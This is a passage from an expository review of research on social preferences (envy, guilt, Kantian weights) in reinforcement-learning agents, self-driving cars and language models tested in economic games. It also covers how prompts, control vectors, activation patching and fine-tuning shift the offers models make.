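McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned the angle into a target for how a group's rewards should be divided:

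shaped reward = own reward − w × |target angle − actual angle|

An agent's actual angle is the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by its own. It is 45° if everyone earns the same and about 72° if the others earn three times as much. Populations of 30 agents trained in Cleanup and in a version of Harvest, with five playing at a time. In some populations every agent had the same target angle, and in others the targets varied around an average. The equality score is 1 when everyone earns the same and 0 when one agent earns everything.

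| Targets | Harvest: total | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, around 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, around 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The groups of pure altruists earned a high total reward but divided it very unequally, which a designer who looked only at the total would have missed. Each agent wanted the others to have the apples, but someone had to take them, so a few agents specialised in doing so.

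McKee and colleagues attribute the mixed groups' better results to diversity. However, they trained no population in which every agent had a target of 75°, so the mixed group's success in Cleanup could come from its lower average target.

Groups with an average target of 45° earned almost nothing in Cleanup, which is a more awkward result for anyone who wants to copy people. These groups are more generous than people are, since psychologists class about half of people as prosocial, which means near 45°, and about 40% as individualistic, near 0°. One reason for the failure is that equal rewards meet a 45° target even when everyone has next to nothing. Another may be the weight w, which McKee and colleagues set by trial at 0.2 for Harvest and 0.1 for Cleanup, using groups of altruists. A group at 45° might have needed a different value. The right weight also depends on the size of the rewards,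 because an angle stays the same when all rewards double. If apples were worth 100 each, the same w would have almost no effect.

In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) later found that mixed targets produce different styles of play in a wider range of games. An agent trained against this variety coped better with unfamiliar partners in some situations. Creating varied training partners is a more modest use for social preferences, and it doesn't require the angles to match those of real people.

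### Reading a driver's orientation from the road

A self-driving car that has to merge into traffic needs to know whether the driver behind will let it in. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, estimated social value orientation from how cars move. They used a different formula:

utility = cos(angle) × own reward + sin(angle) × other's reward

At 45° this driver maximises the total, whereas McKee and colleagues' agent is rewarded for equal shares. Of the two earlier contracts, $40 each or $40 for itself and $75 for the other side, the driver's formula ranks the second higher and the agent's formula ranks the first higher. A designer who copied an angle from one system into the other would therefore get a different preference.

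Schwarting and colleagues first learned from recorded traffic what drivers value in general. They then predicted the path a driver would take for each possible angle and chose the angle whose path came closest to the real one. They tested the method on 92 merges on a Californian highway. Compared with a model that treats other cars as obstacles keeping to their lanes, prediction error was 5.3% lower for a model of selfish drivers who react to each other, 17.9% lower with the best fixed angle for each driver, and 24.7% lower when the angle could change during the merge. About 5 points of the paper's headline 25% reduction therefore come from modelling how drivers react to each other, not from social preferences.

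The gain from letting the angle change raises doubts about what the angle measures. In one merge, the driver behind looked selfish at two seconds, generous at five seconds when he dropped back, and selfish again once the other car had merged. A lasting preference wouldn't change twice in a few seconds. In *SocialTraj* (2025), a later system, the estimate for a merging car rose from about 0° to nearly 45° and then towards 135°. In Schwarting and colleagues' formula, any angle above 90° would mean that the driver wants to be worse off.

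Other researchers have criticised the measure itself. *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow* (2025) argues that people drive according to how urgent their trip is, so inferring selfishness from their driving is unfair. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) points out that a single angle does not distinguish reckless drivers, who care little even about themselves, from selfish ones. An angle can still help a car predict what a driver will do in the next few seconds, even if it reveals nothing about the driver's character.

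Schwarting and colleagues let the user or the situation determine the angle for the car's own behaviour. They found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of, and suggest that the car might also become more competitive when merging. They also say that a prosocial setting may be desirable, and the measurements alone can't be used to choose between the two.

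### Rewards that others keep private

Most of the agents in the apple games could see what everyone else had earned, which no bargaining agent can. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) had each agent learn a model of its own reward and use it to estimate the others' rewards from what it saw them do. For example, an agent that has learned that an apple is worth 1 can estimate its neighbours' rewards by counting the apples they eat. In Cleanup and in a game where some agents must hold a lever so that others can leave a room, the best of these agents did as well as agents that saw the true rewards. In Harvest, the agents that saw the true rewards produced more, but almost all of the extra went to one agent.

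Mohamed and colleagues found more generally that the most productive settings often left one agent with almost nothing. They therefore gave agents a record of who had been ahead in earlier rounds, and discounted the gains of the agents who had been ahead. In the lever game, the agents then shared the costly job instead of leaving it to the same agents each time.

The method works best when everyone values the same things equally. Otherwise, as Mohamed and colleagues point out, the agent estimates what it would have earned in the other's place. The bike's owner would sell for anything above $30, so her agent would assume the bike is worth $30 to the buyer too. It would then calculate that a buyer who pays $50 loses $20, when he actually gains $20. With a weight of 0.6 on the gap between their gains, the agent would sell the bike for $30 instead of $50.

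## Measuring the preferences a language model already shows

The networks in the apple games started untrained, so everything they learned came from playing. Developers have already trained a language model on a huge amount of human writing, probably including many accounts of economic games, and then on people's ratings. Any new training starts from the tendencies this leaves. A designer who wants a guilt weight β of 0.3 has to make a selfish model more generous and a very generous one less so. She also can't tell what her training changed unless she measured the model beforehand.

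### GPT-4o in the Tilburg games

In the February 2026 version of their paper, Lu and colleagues report how the August 2024 release of GPT-4o played van Leeuwen and Alger's 18 games. They ran 50 sessions and started a new conversation for each game, so the model could not see its earlier answers. Like the participants in Tilburg, it gave full plans and guesses, but each point stood for an imaginary 50 cents. They also tested o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models trained for step-by-step reasoning.

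| Choice | People | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates first | 30% | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Trust game: hands the money over | 44% | 97% | 0% | 1% |
| Trust game: returns money | 33% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Ultimatum game: offers an even split | 51% | 96% | 2% | 1% |
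| Ultimatum game: accepts an uneven offer | 91% | 92% | 100% | 100% |

The two small models behaved almost exactly like *homo economicus*, while GPT-4o cooperated far more than people and hardly reacted to the payoffs. In 12 of the games, a second player can repay a kind first move, which requires a β of between 0.08 and 0.56, depending on the game. The share of people who repaid fell from about half in the easiest of these games to 15% in the most demanding, while GPT-4o's share stayed between 86% and 100%. GPT-4o reacted clearly to payoffs only in the ultimatum game, where it accepted 20 points out of 100 in 96% of sessions but 15 points in only 54%.

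Lu and colleagues then estimated the model's weights with the same formula and method that van Leeuwen and Alger had used for people:

| | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Envy (α) | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Guilt (β) | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Kantian weight (κ) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Noise (λ) | 1.77 | 7.19 |

With a λ of 1.77, the model is nearly 300 times as likely to choose a plan as one worth 10 points less, while people are about four times as likely.

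The guilt weight has a standard error of only 0.01, but the games can't measure it that precisely. None of them requires a β above 0.56, so a player with a β of 0.9 would make nearly the same choices as one with 0.61. Lu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may be following a fixed rule, "cooperate when possible", without weighing anything. The rule and the weight lead to the same choices in all 12 games, but they would differ in a game that required a higher β. Suppose keeping the money gives the second player 80 points and the first 35, while returning some gives each of them 45. Returning some means giving up 35 points to remove a gap of 45, which takes a β of 0.78, so a model with a β of 0.61 would keep the money while a model following the rule would return some.

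Lu and colleagues therefore call their estimates "pseudo-true values", meaning the values that make the formula fit the choices as closely as possible, even if the formula is wrong. The estimates also differ between publications. The essay by Chen, Hansen and Lu gives GPT-4o a β of 0.67 and an α of 0.18. A responder with the higher α estimate would refuse an offer of 20 points out of 100, but GPT-4o almost always accepted that offer in the February data, so the lower α fits those data better.

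### The same model with different instructions

For their main results, Lu and colleagues rewrote the Tilburg instructions to suit a machine better. GPT-4o cooperated after a defection in 2% of cases with the rewritten instructions, compared with 95% when it was given the instructions that the human participants had read.

In the prisoner's dilemma that pays 25 points each if both players defect, a second player who cooperates with a defector gets 10 points and the first player gets 90. If envy is his only motive, he cooperates only with an α of −0.19 or lower, which means he likes to see the other player get ahead. The refined instructions give an α of 0.04. Lu and colleagues describe the two patterns as qualitatively similar, which is fair for the other choices in the table, but the response to a defection may be the most important one to get right for an agent that will meet dishonest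 sellers.

The standard errors don't cover this kind of uncertainty. Fifty sessions with one set of instructions are repeated measurements of the same model, unlike a sample of 50 people, who each have their own preferences. Raising the imaginary value of a point from 50 cents to $5,000 had little effect, but tests with imaginary money can't show how a model would treat its owner's real money.

### Trust, and what models expect of others

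GPT-4o guessed that 64% of other players would return money in the trust game. Given such guesses, even a selfish first player would hand the money over in all six versions. In the least favourable version, the model guessed 60%. At that rate, handing the money over would earn 34 points on average, compared with 30 for keeping it. Handing it over 97% of the time, as GPT-4o did, is therefore not evidence of generosity, unlike returning money as the second player.

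In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) typed trust games into the public websites of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. All three models sent and returned money without being told to be kind or selfish. In a single game, they showed about as much trust as people did, but over several rounds with the same partner, their responses to the partner's moves seemed random. The human comparison group had only 82 participants, all women, and the models played against themselves.

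In some newer work, models still react oddly to a partner's record. *Social Priors* (2026) gave $10 to models that had received either prosocial or antisocial training and asked how much they would send to a partner. Both kinds sent nothing to a partner who had exploited them in three exchanges. When the record showed ten such exchanges, the prosocial models sent $4.30, although more evidence of cheating should have made them more cautious. The description of the partner also mattered. After ten exchanges in which the partner had repaid them, the antisocial models sent $7.30 to an unspecified person and $3.70 to someone who used an AI assistant, the kind of person a bargaining agent will often deal with.

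A designer can try to measure such expectations separately from preferences. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) does this for 20 models, including some from the GPT-5 family. It repeatedly turns a model's guesses about a partner into evidence for its next guesses until the guesses stabilise, and treats the result as the model's initial expectation. These expectations helped predict how models repaid trust, which suggests that some of what looks like a preference for reciprocity depends on what a model expects of others.

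### Models released in 2026

The largest set of measurements on newer models shows that old results may be a poor guide to their behaviour. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games against each other and against fixed strategies. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

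A model's cooperation rate was more closely related to its developer than to its size or generation. Anthropic's four larger models cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time. Google's rate rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Affonso warns that a firm moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but the paper's own figures imply that defection rose only from about half of all moves to 94%.

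These rates can't be converted directly into a guilt weight, because most of the games lasted several rounds. A selfish player may cooperate early to keep a profitable partnership going. The last of ten rounds is more informative, since nobody can respond to what happens there:

| Model | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | under 3% | under 3% |

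People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round. In Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, both players earn 3 points if they cooperate, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 while the other gets nothing. A player who is sure the other will cooperate needs a β of at least 0.4 to cooperate in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro's early cooperation would suggest a substantial β, but its last move fits a β of zero. Claude Opus 4.6 may really prefer to cooperate, or it may just not apply the logic of a final round. Affonso acknowledges that the experiment can't tell these explanations apart.

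Cooperation also did not carry over to bargaining. Models that cooperated about 70% of the time did not request a smaller share when dividing a sum. A firm that chose a model because it cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma could still get one that bargains hard.

### Open models in the dictator game

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, studied ten models that anyone can download and run. In their dictator game, Player A offers part of a pot to Player B, who can accept or reject it. If B rejects the offer, A keeps everything, so A has no reason to fear rejection. The study also included a game in which A divides the pot and B chooses which portion to take. Even a selfish A should divide the pot equally in that game, and the models nearly always did.

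In the dictator game, most models often offered close to half, whatever the size of the pot. But several gave very different answers when asked to advise Player A instead of playing that role. The table below gives approximate average offers when the researchers didn't ask for reasons. One version of the prompt described two players and then assigned the model the role of A, while another addressed the model as "you" from the start. The last column gives the estimated guilt weight.

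| Model | As adviser to A | In the role of A | As "you" | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% | 3.7 |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% | 1.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% | 2.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% | 2.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% | 1.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | none |

An agent that sells a bike for its owner is in some ways more like an adviser than a player, since the money isn't its own. A designer who measured Llama 4 Scout as a player would expect it to give away almost half of the pot, but it might give away almost nothing when the pot belongs to someone else.

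Cook and colleagues fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to these offers. They use α for the dislike of having more and β for the dislike of having less, the reverse of the usual symbols, and report the weights as logarithms. The table gives the guilt weights converted to the ordinary scale. They could not estimate a guilt weight for Gemma 3 because its offers never varied.

They conclude that every estimated model except Llama 4 Maverick dislikes inequality more than people do. The sizes of the estimates are hard to believe, though. Those models all have a guilt weight above 1, which implies that they would throw money away to reduce a lead, and nobody tested whether they would. The dictator game alone also can't determine the weights. In this version of the formula, the probability of each offer depends on the weights relative to the noise, so larger weights with more noise can give the same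 probabilities as smaller weights with less.

For Mistral Small 3.1, Cook and colleagues' figures correspond to a guilt weight of 1.53, an envy weight of 2.09 and noise equal to 0.29 of the pot. A guilt weight of 0.85, an envy weight of 0.38 and noise of 0.10 would give each offer the same probability as those figures do. Any guilt weight above about 0.70 fits equally well if the envy weight and noise are adjusted to match and the envy weight isn't negative. That minimum is twice the human mean of 0.331 in Nunnari and Pozzi's collection, so the data support the claim that this model's guilt weight is higher than the human mean, but not the published size. They don't support the same claim about envy, because an envy weight of 0.38 fits equally well and is below the human mean of 0.467.

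### Disguises, characters and control vectors

Cook and colleagues next tried to change what the models offered. One method, which they call prompt masking, was to disguise the dictator game as a business problem. In one example, a currency trader holds a position worth $100,000 and can offer it to a bank at a discount. If the bank declines, the trader sells at the market price and gets the full $100,000. The discount takes the place of the gift, and the trader earns the most by offering no discount.

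Offers generally moved towards zero as the disguises became more anonymous and technical, and both Llama 4 models offered no discount in the currency versions. A β estimated from the plain dictator game would therefore not have predicted how the same models behaved in a market with the same payoffs.

Giving a model a character had less effect. Cook and colleagues used 60 invented Americans, each with an age, job, home and short biography. The choice of character explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6% for each of the other six models tested this way. When Mistral Small 3.1 played an accountant, it offered 45% and justified the offer in an accountant's language. Telling an agent to act like a particular customer may therefore change its explanations more than its offers.

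The third method changes the model's internal activity directly. The researchers gave each model pairs of prompts that differed in only a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" in one and "a fair and equitable agent" in the other. They recorded the numbers passing through the network for each prompt and called the difference a **control vector**. Adding this vector while the model plays pushes its offers towards zero, and subtracting it pushes them towards half. The vectors came from the currency game but also shifted offers in the plain dictator game. Even Gemma 3 made more equal offers when the researchers used extreme settings.

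A designer can adjust the strength of a control vector, but that strength is not a value of β. She would have to find out by experiment which strength produces which offers, and the answer could change with the situation. Cook and colleagues found that models behaved less consistently in a more complex task, in which they searched for a job. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage below the unemployment benefit they would lose by taking the job.

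### When the model has read the experiment

The famous games appear in many textbooks and papers, so a model may recognise one and repeat text from its training data. Cook and colleagues compare such a model to an economics student who knows the standard answer. When they asked for reasons, several models referred to research on the ultimatum game. Phi 4's stated reason for a 40% offer in the dictator game was that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted".

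That is a sensible reason in an ultimatum game, but here a rejection would have left Player A with the whole pot. Gemma 3's explanation for a tiny offer contained the same mistake, since it relied on the other player accepting "something rather than nothing". If these explanations reflect what produced the offers, both models misread the game, and Phi 4's offer is evidence of caution about rejection rather than guilt. The wording may have encouraged the mistake, because it let the second player accept or reject the offer, which most dictator games don't.

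The disguised versions seem to have prevented some of this recognition, since the models' written reasoning referred less to the academic literature. However, the disguise also changes what is normal. People expect a player in a game to share a windfall, but few would expect a trader to give a bank a present. People might also offer less in the disguised version, and Cook and colleagues did not test human participants, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to recognition.

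Removing every trace of the original game may be the wrong aim, because an estimate from a game the model recognises can still predict how it will act when a customer describes a problem in similar words. To predict how the model will handle rents or invoices, a designer has to test it on those tasks, with payoffs that no textbook answer covers. If one set of weights fits the choices in all of these settings, the case for treating those weights as a preference becomes much stronger.

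### Whether training for users makes models less like people

A **base model** is a language model before its developers train it to be a useful assistant. During that training, people rate the model's answers and reward what they approve of, which may differ from how they behave themselves.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their trained versions. They showed both models the history of a game up to the point where a person had to decide, and recorded how likely each model considered each choice. They repeated this for 10,050 human decisions and checked which model's probabilities were more closely correlated with what people had done. They later added two sets of decisions that involved no history. After they removed models whose answers were unusable, the better predictor was:

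| Decisions | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum | 75 | 4 |
| Buying on a seller's word | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games, such as the prisoner's dilemma | 81 | 13 |
| Matrix games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 to 22 in games with several rounds but lost in the other two. The same reversal appeared within single games. Trained models won 61 to 32 in the first round of bargaining, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues think that people's first decisions are closer to textbook behaviour, while later ones depend more on gratitude and retaliation, which raters may not endorse.

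Base models still won about five times as often when both versions received identical prompts, so differences in prompts don't explain the result. There is less independent evidence than the tally suggests, because about 40% of the comparisons in the repeated games come from one model family, Qwen. The people had played against language models, but they either didn't know this or knew only that it was possible.

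The pattern extends beyond economic games. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested three families of models on Psych-201, a collection of hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. Post-trained models predicted people's responses less well than base models in almost every comparison. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. But in the Qwen family, the gap grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

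The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning, so the overall figure may not apply to social preferences. Binz and colleagues also found that telling a model a participant's age, sex, nationality and other details hardly improved its predictions of that person's choices. Training can also make a model a better predictor. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on records of human choices, improved by 0.28 standard deviations on experiments it had not seen.

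A bargaining agent may therefore predict a buyer's response to a third low offer better with a base model, but this doesn't justify letting the base model decide how to treat the buyer.

### Compromise without reciprocity

Pairs of models and pairs of people may reach similar results in different ways. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave 800 copies of Llama-3.3-70B a task that 764 people had already done. Players searched for food at one of nine locations, where larger rewards came with a greater risk of attack. They first played alone and then in pairs for 60 rounds. Each pair searched at the midpoint of its members' choices and shared the result equally. The researchers used short descriptions to make some copies cautious and others bold.

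On average, both people and models moved towards their partners' choices, but they did so in different ways, which a designer who looked only at the averages would have missed. Round by round, people moved further when they were far from their partner, and they responded when the partner had just moved towards them. The models reacted only weakly to distance, and Okada and colleagues found no detectable response to the partner's last move. Cautious models also conceded more than bold ones, whereas among people the bold partner conceded more.

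When the researchers fitted a formula that includes the partner's outcome, the average weight on that outcome was 0.21 for the copies of the model and 0.34 for people. For 42% of the copies, the weight was zero or negative. Raising the average to 0.34 would match the human average, but it would not make the copies respond to a partner's concession. A designer who wants reciprocity would still need to look for it in the sequence of moves, because a model can end up near its partner without responding to any of the partner's moves. The experiment covers a single model, and the descriptions that made the copies cautious or bold may also have made them less flexible.

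## Changing a language model's social preferences

A designer who has measured a model's choices and wants different ones can try four methods. They differ in what she has to supply and in where the preference ends up:

| Method | What the designer supplies | Which models it works on | Where the preference ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A description of the preference | Any | In the text of every conversation |
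| Altering internal activity | Prompts that produce opposite behaviour | Models whose internals she can reach | In numbers added while the model runs |
| Fine-tuning on computed choices | A formula and a few hundred solved games | Models she can train | In the trained network |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward and a game to play | Models she can train | In the trained network |

She can use any of them without data on people, and most of the researchers who tested them chose the target preference themselves.

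### Describing the preference in the prompt

Prompting takes the fewest resources and is the easiest method to undo. According to Lu and colleagues, John Horton showed in 2023 that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, reproduced familiar results from experiments such as the dictator game. He also shifted its answers by changing the starting sum or giving it a persona with particular political views.

Lu and colleagues tried two prompts on GPT-4o in the Tilburg games. One told the model to act as a purely self-interested participant and earn as many points as possible. The other told it to also consider whether its action would lead to good outcomes if the other player acted the same way, which is roughly the Kantian question. Neither prompt contained a formula or a weight.

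| Choice | Standard instructions | Selfish prompt | Moral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates first | 97% | 66% | 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates after cooperation | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates after defection | 2% | 34% | 0% |
| Trust game: returns money | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| Ultimatum game: accepts an uneven offer | 92% | 95% | 52% |

A selfish second player never repays cooperation or returns money, but GPT-4o did both almost every time with the selfish prompt. It also began to cooperate with defectors, which doesn't help a player who wants points. The standard instructions had already told it to choose whatever it thought would maximise its points, so its generosity in the first column also went against its instructions.

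The moral prompt made GPT-4o reject low offers more often in the ultimatum game. The model had always accepted 25 points out of 100, but with this prompt it accepted that offer in only 20% of sessions and never accepted 15 points. A Kantian player accepts any offer, so the prompt produced behaviour closer to a demand for fairness than to the Kantian preference it described.

Lu and colleagues tested only one short prompt of each kind. They accept that a longer prompt with detailed instructions or examples might produce the right choices, but object that this would amount to writing the decision rules into the prompt. That may not be a problem for a firm whose agent only sells used bikes.

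Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, found a similar limit in a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. In the dictator game, the model gave away 46.4% of the money with a neutral prompt. Changing one word to describe it as a generous decision-maker raised this to 49.1%, and describing it as a selfish one lowered it to 22.1%. Even with the selfish prompt, the model was almost as generous as the average human dictator, who gives 28%, whereas *homo economicus* would give nothing.

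A score from a psychological test might describe a preference more precisely than an adjective. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) prompted eight models with the social value orientation of real participants. The models then played the **centipede game**, in which two players take turns to stop or pass while a pot grows from 40 units by 40 each turn. Whoever stops takes three quarters of the pot and leaves the rest to the other. Stopping at the first turn gives the first player 30 and the second 10, while stopping at the sixth and last turn gives the second player 180 and the first 60. Both players gain by waiting, but a selfish player stops one turn before the other would, and if both reason this way, the game ends at the first turn.

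Saponara and colleagues used two versions of the game. If the second player passes at the last turn, both players get nothing in one version and half the pot each in the other. The researchers weighted a model's answers for the different scores by how common each score was among the participants, and compared the weighted average with what 326 people had done. On average, the scores narrowed the gap between the models' probability of stopping and people's from 46 to 28 percentage points in the equal-split version, and from 32 to 24 in the other.

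At almost every turn, more prosocial scores made the models less likely to stop. The exception was the last turn of the version that can end with nothing. Passing there hurts both players, and more prosocial scores made the models slightly more likely to stop. The models therefore did more than link the word "prosocial" with passing.

The level of cooperation was much less accurate than its direction. In the version that can end with nothing, a player who tossed a coin at every turn would have come closer to people than six of the eight models did when given the scores. GPT-5.4 Mini matched people best in the equal-split version, but it got less than 23% on the test of the rules that the human participants had taken, so its close match is weak evidence that it weighed the payoffs. A designer could use a customer's score to push an agent in the right direction, but would have to test how far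 it moved.

In a negotiation, a buyer can also try to argue the model out of a preference set by a prompt, because the model receives the buyer's messages as text alongside the owner's description of the preference.

### Changing activity inside the model

Zhang and colleagues then changed Llama's gifts without changing its prompt. They used a **sparse autoencoder**, a separate network, to rewrite the numbers passing through Llama, called **activations**, as a much longer list of features. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable idea, and only a few are active at any moment.

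They compared the features that were active under the generous prompt with those active under the selfish one, and kept the 2,048 that differed most, about one in 4,000. Some were more active in tasks that need step-by-step reasoning, and others in tasks that need quick associations.

A feature can differ between two prompts without affecting the answer, so Zhang and colleagues used **activation patching** to test which features affect it. They ran the model with the generous prompt but replaced the values of chosen features with those recorded under the selfish prompt. Replacing the 328 features linked to step-by-step reasoning cut the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, over a third of the 27-point difference between the two prompts. Replacing the features linked to quick associations cut it by 1.0 point, and replacing a random set of the same size from the remaining features cut it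 by 0.6 points.

The researchers also looked at which words each feature made more likely. Features that promoted words such as "split", "equal" or "zero" had a large effect on gifts, while features that promoted words such as "sad" or "fun" had little. Llama's generosity in this game seems to depend more on ideas about how to divide money than on anything like sympathy, which fits the suspicion that models follow a rule about even splits.

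Patching needs a recording of the opposite behaviour for each prompt. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues combined the differences into a single steering vector, which works much like Cook and colleagues' control vectors. Adding it under a neutral prompt moved gifts towards half, and subtracting it moved them towards zero.

However, the vector changes more than one preference. In the ultimatum game, steering Llama in the generous direction raised both the offers it made and the lowest offer it would accept. Someone who simply cares about the other player's payoff would accept less. In terms of Fehr and Schmidt's formula, Llama behaves as though the vector had raised its envy as well as its guilt, so a designer who wanted to raise only guilt would need a different vector.

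In the trust game, adding the same vector raised the share of its money that Llama handed over from 16.4% to 43.2%, and adding the opposite vector lowered it to 2.8%. Trust depends on more than kindness, so an owner who adds this vector to make her agent kinder might also make it more willing to ship goods before the buyer has paid.

The method also requires access to the model's activations, which a firm that rents a closed model over the internet usually can't read or change. Zhang and colleagues could use a ready-made autoencoder for Llama 3.1.

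### Training on choices computed from a formula

Fine-tuning lets a designer start from a formula with known weights. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o into two agents, a selfish *homo economicus* and a moral *homo moralis* with a Kantian weight κ of 0.5 and no envy or guilt. Every training example was a sequential prisoner's dilemma with a worked solution.

In one example, each player gets 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator 34. The solution also depends on expectations about the other player, which Lu and colleagues took from the Tilburg experiment. They assumed that 33% of others cooperate when moving first, 28% cooperate after the other player cooperates, and 11% cooperate after a defection. These figures are the participants' average guesses about one another, which were close to the actual rates.

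A selfish first player compares two expected payoffs:

cooperate: 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16

defect: 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72

The correct answer for the selfish agent is to cooperate as first player and defect as second. She cooperates first because, if the other player then defects, she gets only 4 points less than if she had defected too (34 against 38). As second player she earns more by defecting whatever the other has done. She gets 90 rather than 81 if the other cooperated, and 38 rather than 34 if the other defected.

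The moral agent gives half its weight to what a player would earn if both followed the same plan. Each player is equally likely to move first, so every figure below is an average over the two roles:

| Plan | Expected own payoff | Payoff if both follow it | Score at κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 49.4 | 38 | 43.7 |
| Cooperate first, always defect second | 51.2 | 62 | 56.6 |
| Cooperate first, answer cooperation with cooperation | 49.7 | 81 | 65.3 |

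Answering cooperation with cooperation lowers the moral agent's expected payoff by about 1.5 points but adds 19 points to what it would earn if both players followed the plan, so it cooperates. Any κ above about 0.07 leads to the same choice, so this example can teach a model to be somewhat Kantian, but not whether its κ should be 0.5 or the Tilburg average of 0.10.

Lu and colleagues used 400 examples for each agent, with payoffs drawn from whole numbers between 0 and 100. For 320 of them, they kept only payoffs for which the agent's best plan differed from the best plan of other types, such as an altruist or an inequity-averse player. They chose the other 80 at random. This filter separates kinds of motive, but they don't mention choosing payoffs to separate one value of κ from another.

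Only the expectations in these examples came from human data. Lu and colleagues gave the moral agent a κ of 0.5, five times the Tilburg participants' average, to weight self-interest and morality equally. They set guilt to zero, although the participants' average was 0.24. The experiment therefore tests whether training can install a chosen preference. Installing a measured preference would take the same steps with different numbers, plus examples that distinguish a κ of 0.10 from zero.

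### What the two agents learned

After the training, both agents played the 18 Tilburg games, and Lu and colleagues estimated their weights in the same way as for people:

| | GPT-4o before | Selfish agent (target) | Moral agent (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envy (α) | 0.04 | −0.03 (0) | −0.01 (0) |
| Guilt (β) | 0.61 | 0.22 (0) | 0.44 (0) |
| Kantian weight (κ) | 0.05 | 0.17 (0) | 0.41 (0.5) |
| Noise (λ) | 1.8 | 4.5 | 2.4 |

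The moral agent came close to its target for κ, but its guilt remained close to GPT-4o's. The selfish agent's guilt fell by nearly two thirds, but its κ moved away from zero. By these estimates, the selfish agent is about as guilt-prone as the average Tilburg participant and more Kantian, so it did not turn out selfish.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the small training set may be the cause, or that κ is hard to estimate when an agent expects others to act as it does. A more basic problem is that both agents made choices that their formulas give them no reason to make.

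In the prisoner's dilemma that pays 65 points each for mutual cooperation and 25 each for mutual defection, the selfish agent guessed that 48% of others would cooperate after it had cooperated, and that 47% would cooperate after it had defected. A lone defector gets 90 in this game and a lone cooperator 10. By its own guesses, the agent could expect:

cooperate: 0.48 × 65 + 0.52 × 10 = 36.4

defect: 0.47 × 90 + 0.53 × 25 = 55.6

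The model cooperated in all 50 sessions, giving up about 19 points each time. It also cooperated first every time in the other five prisoner's dilemmas, where its guesses favoured defection too. Lu and colleagues think the filter may have caused this. Inequity-averse players tend to defect first, so the examples that distinguished the selfish agent from them were often ones where it should cooperate. The model may have learned to cooperate first as a habit, without learning the comparison that justified it.

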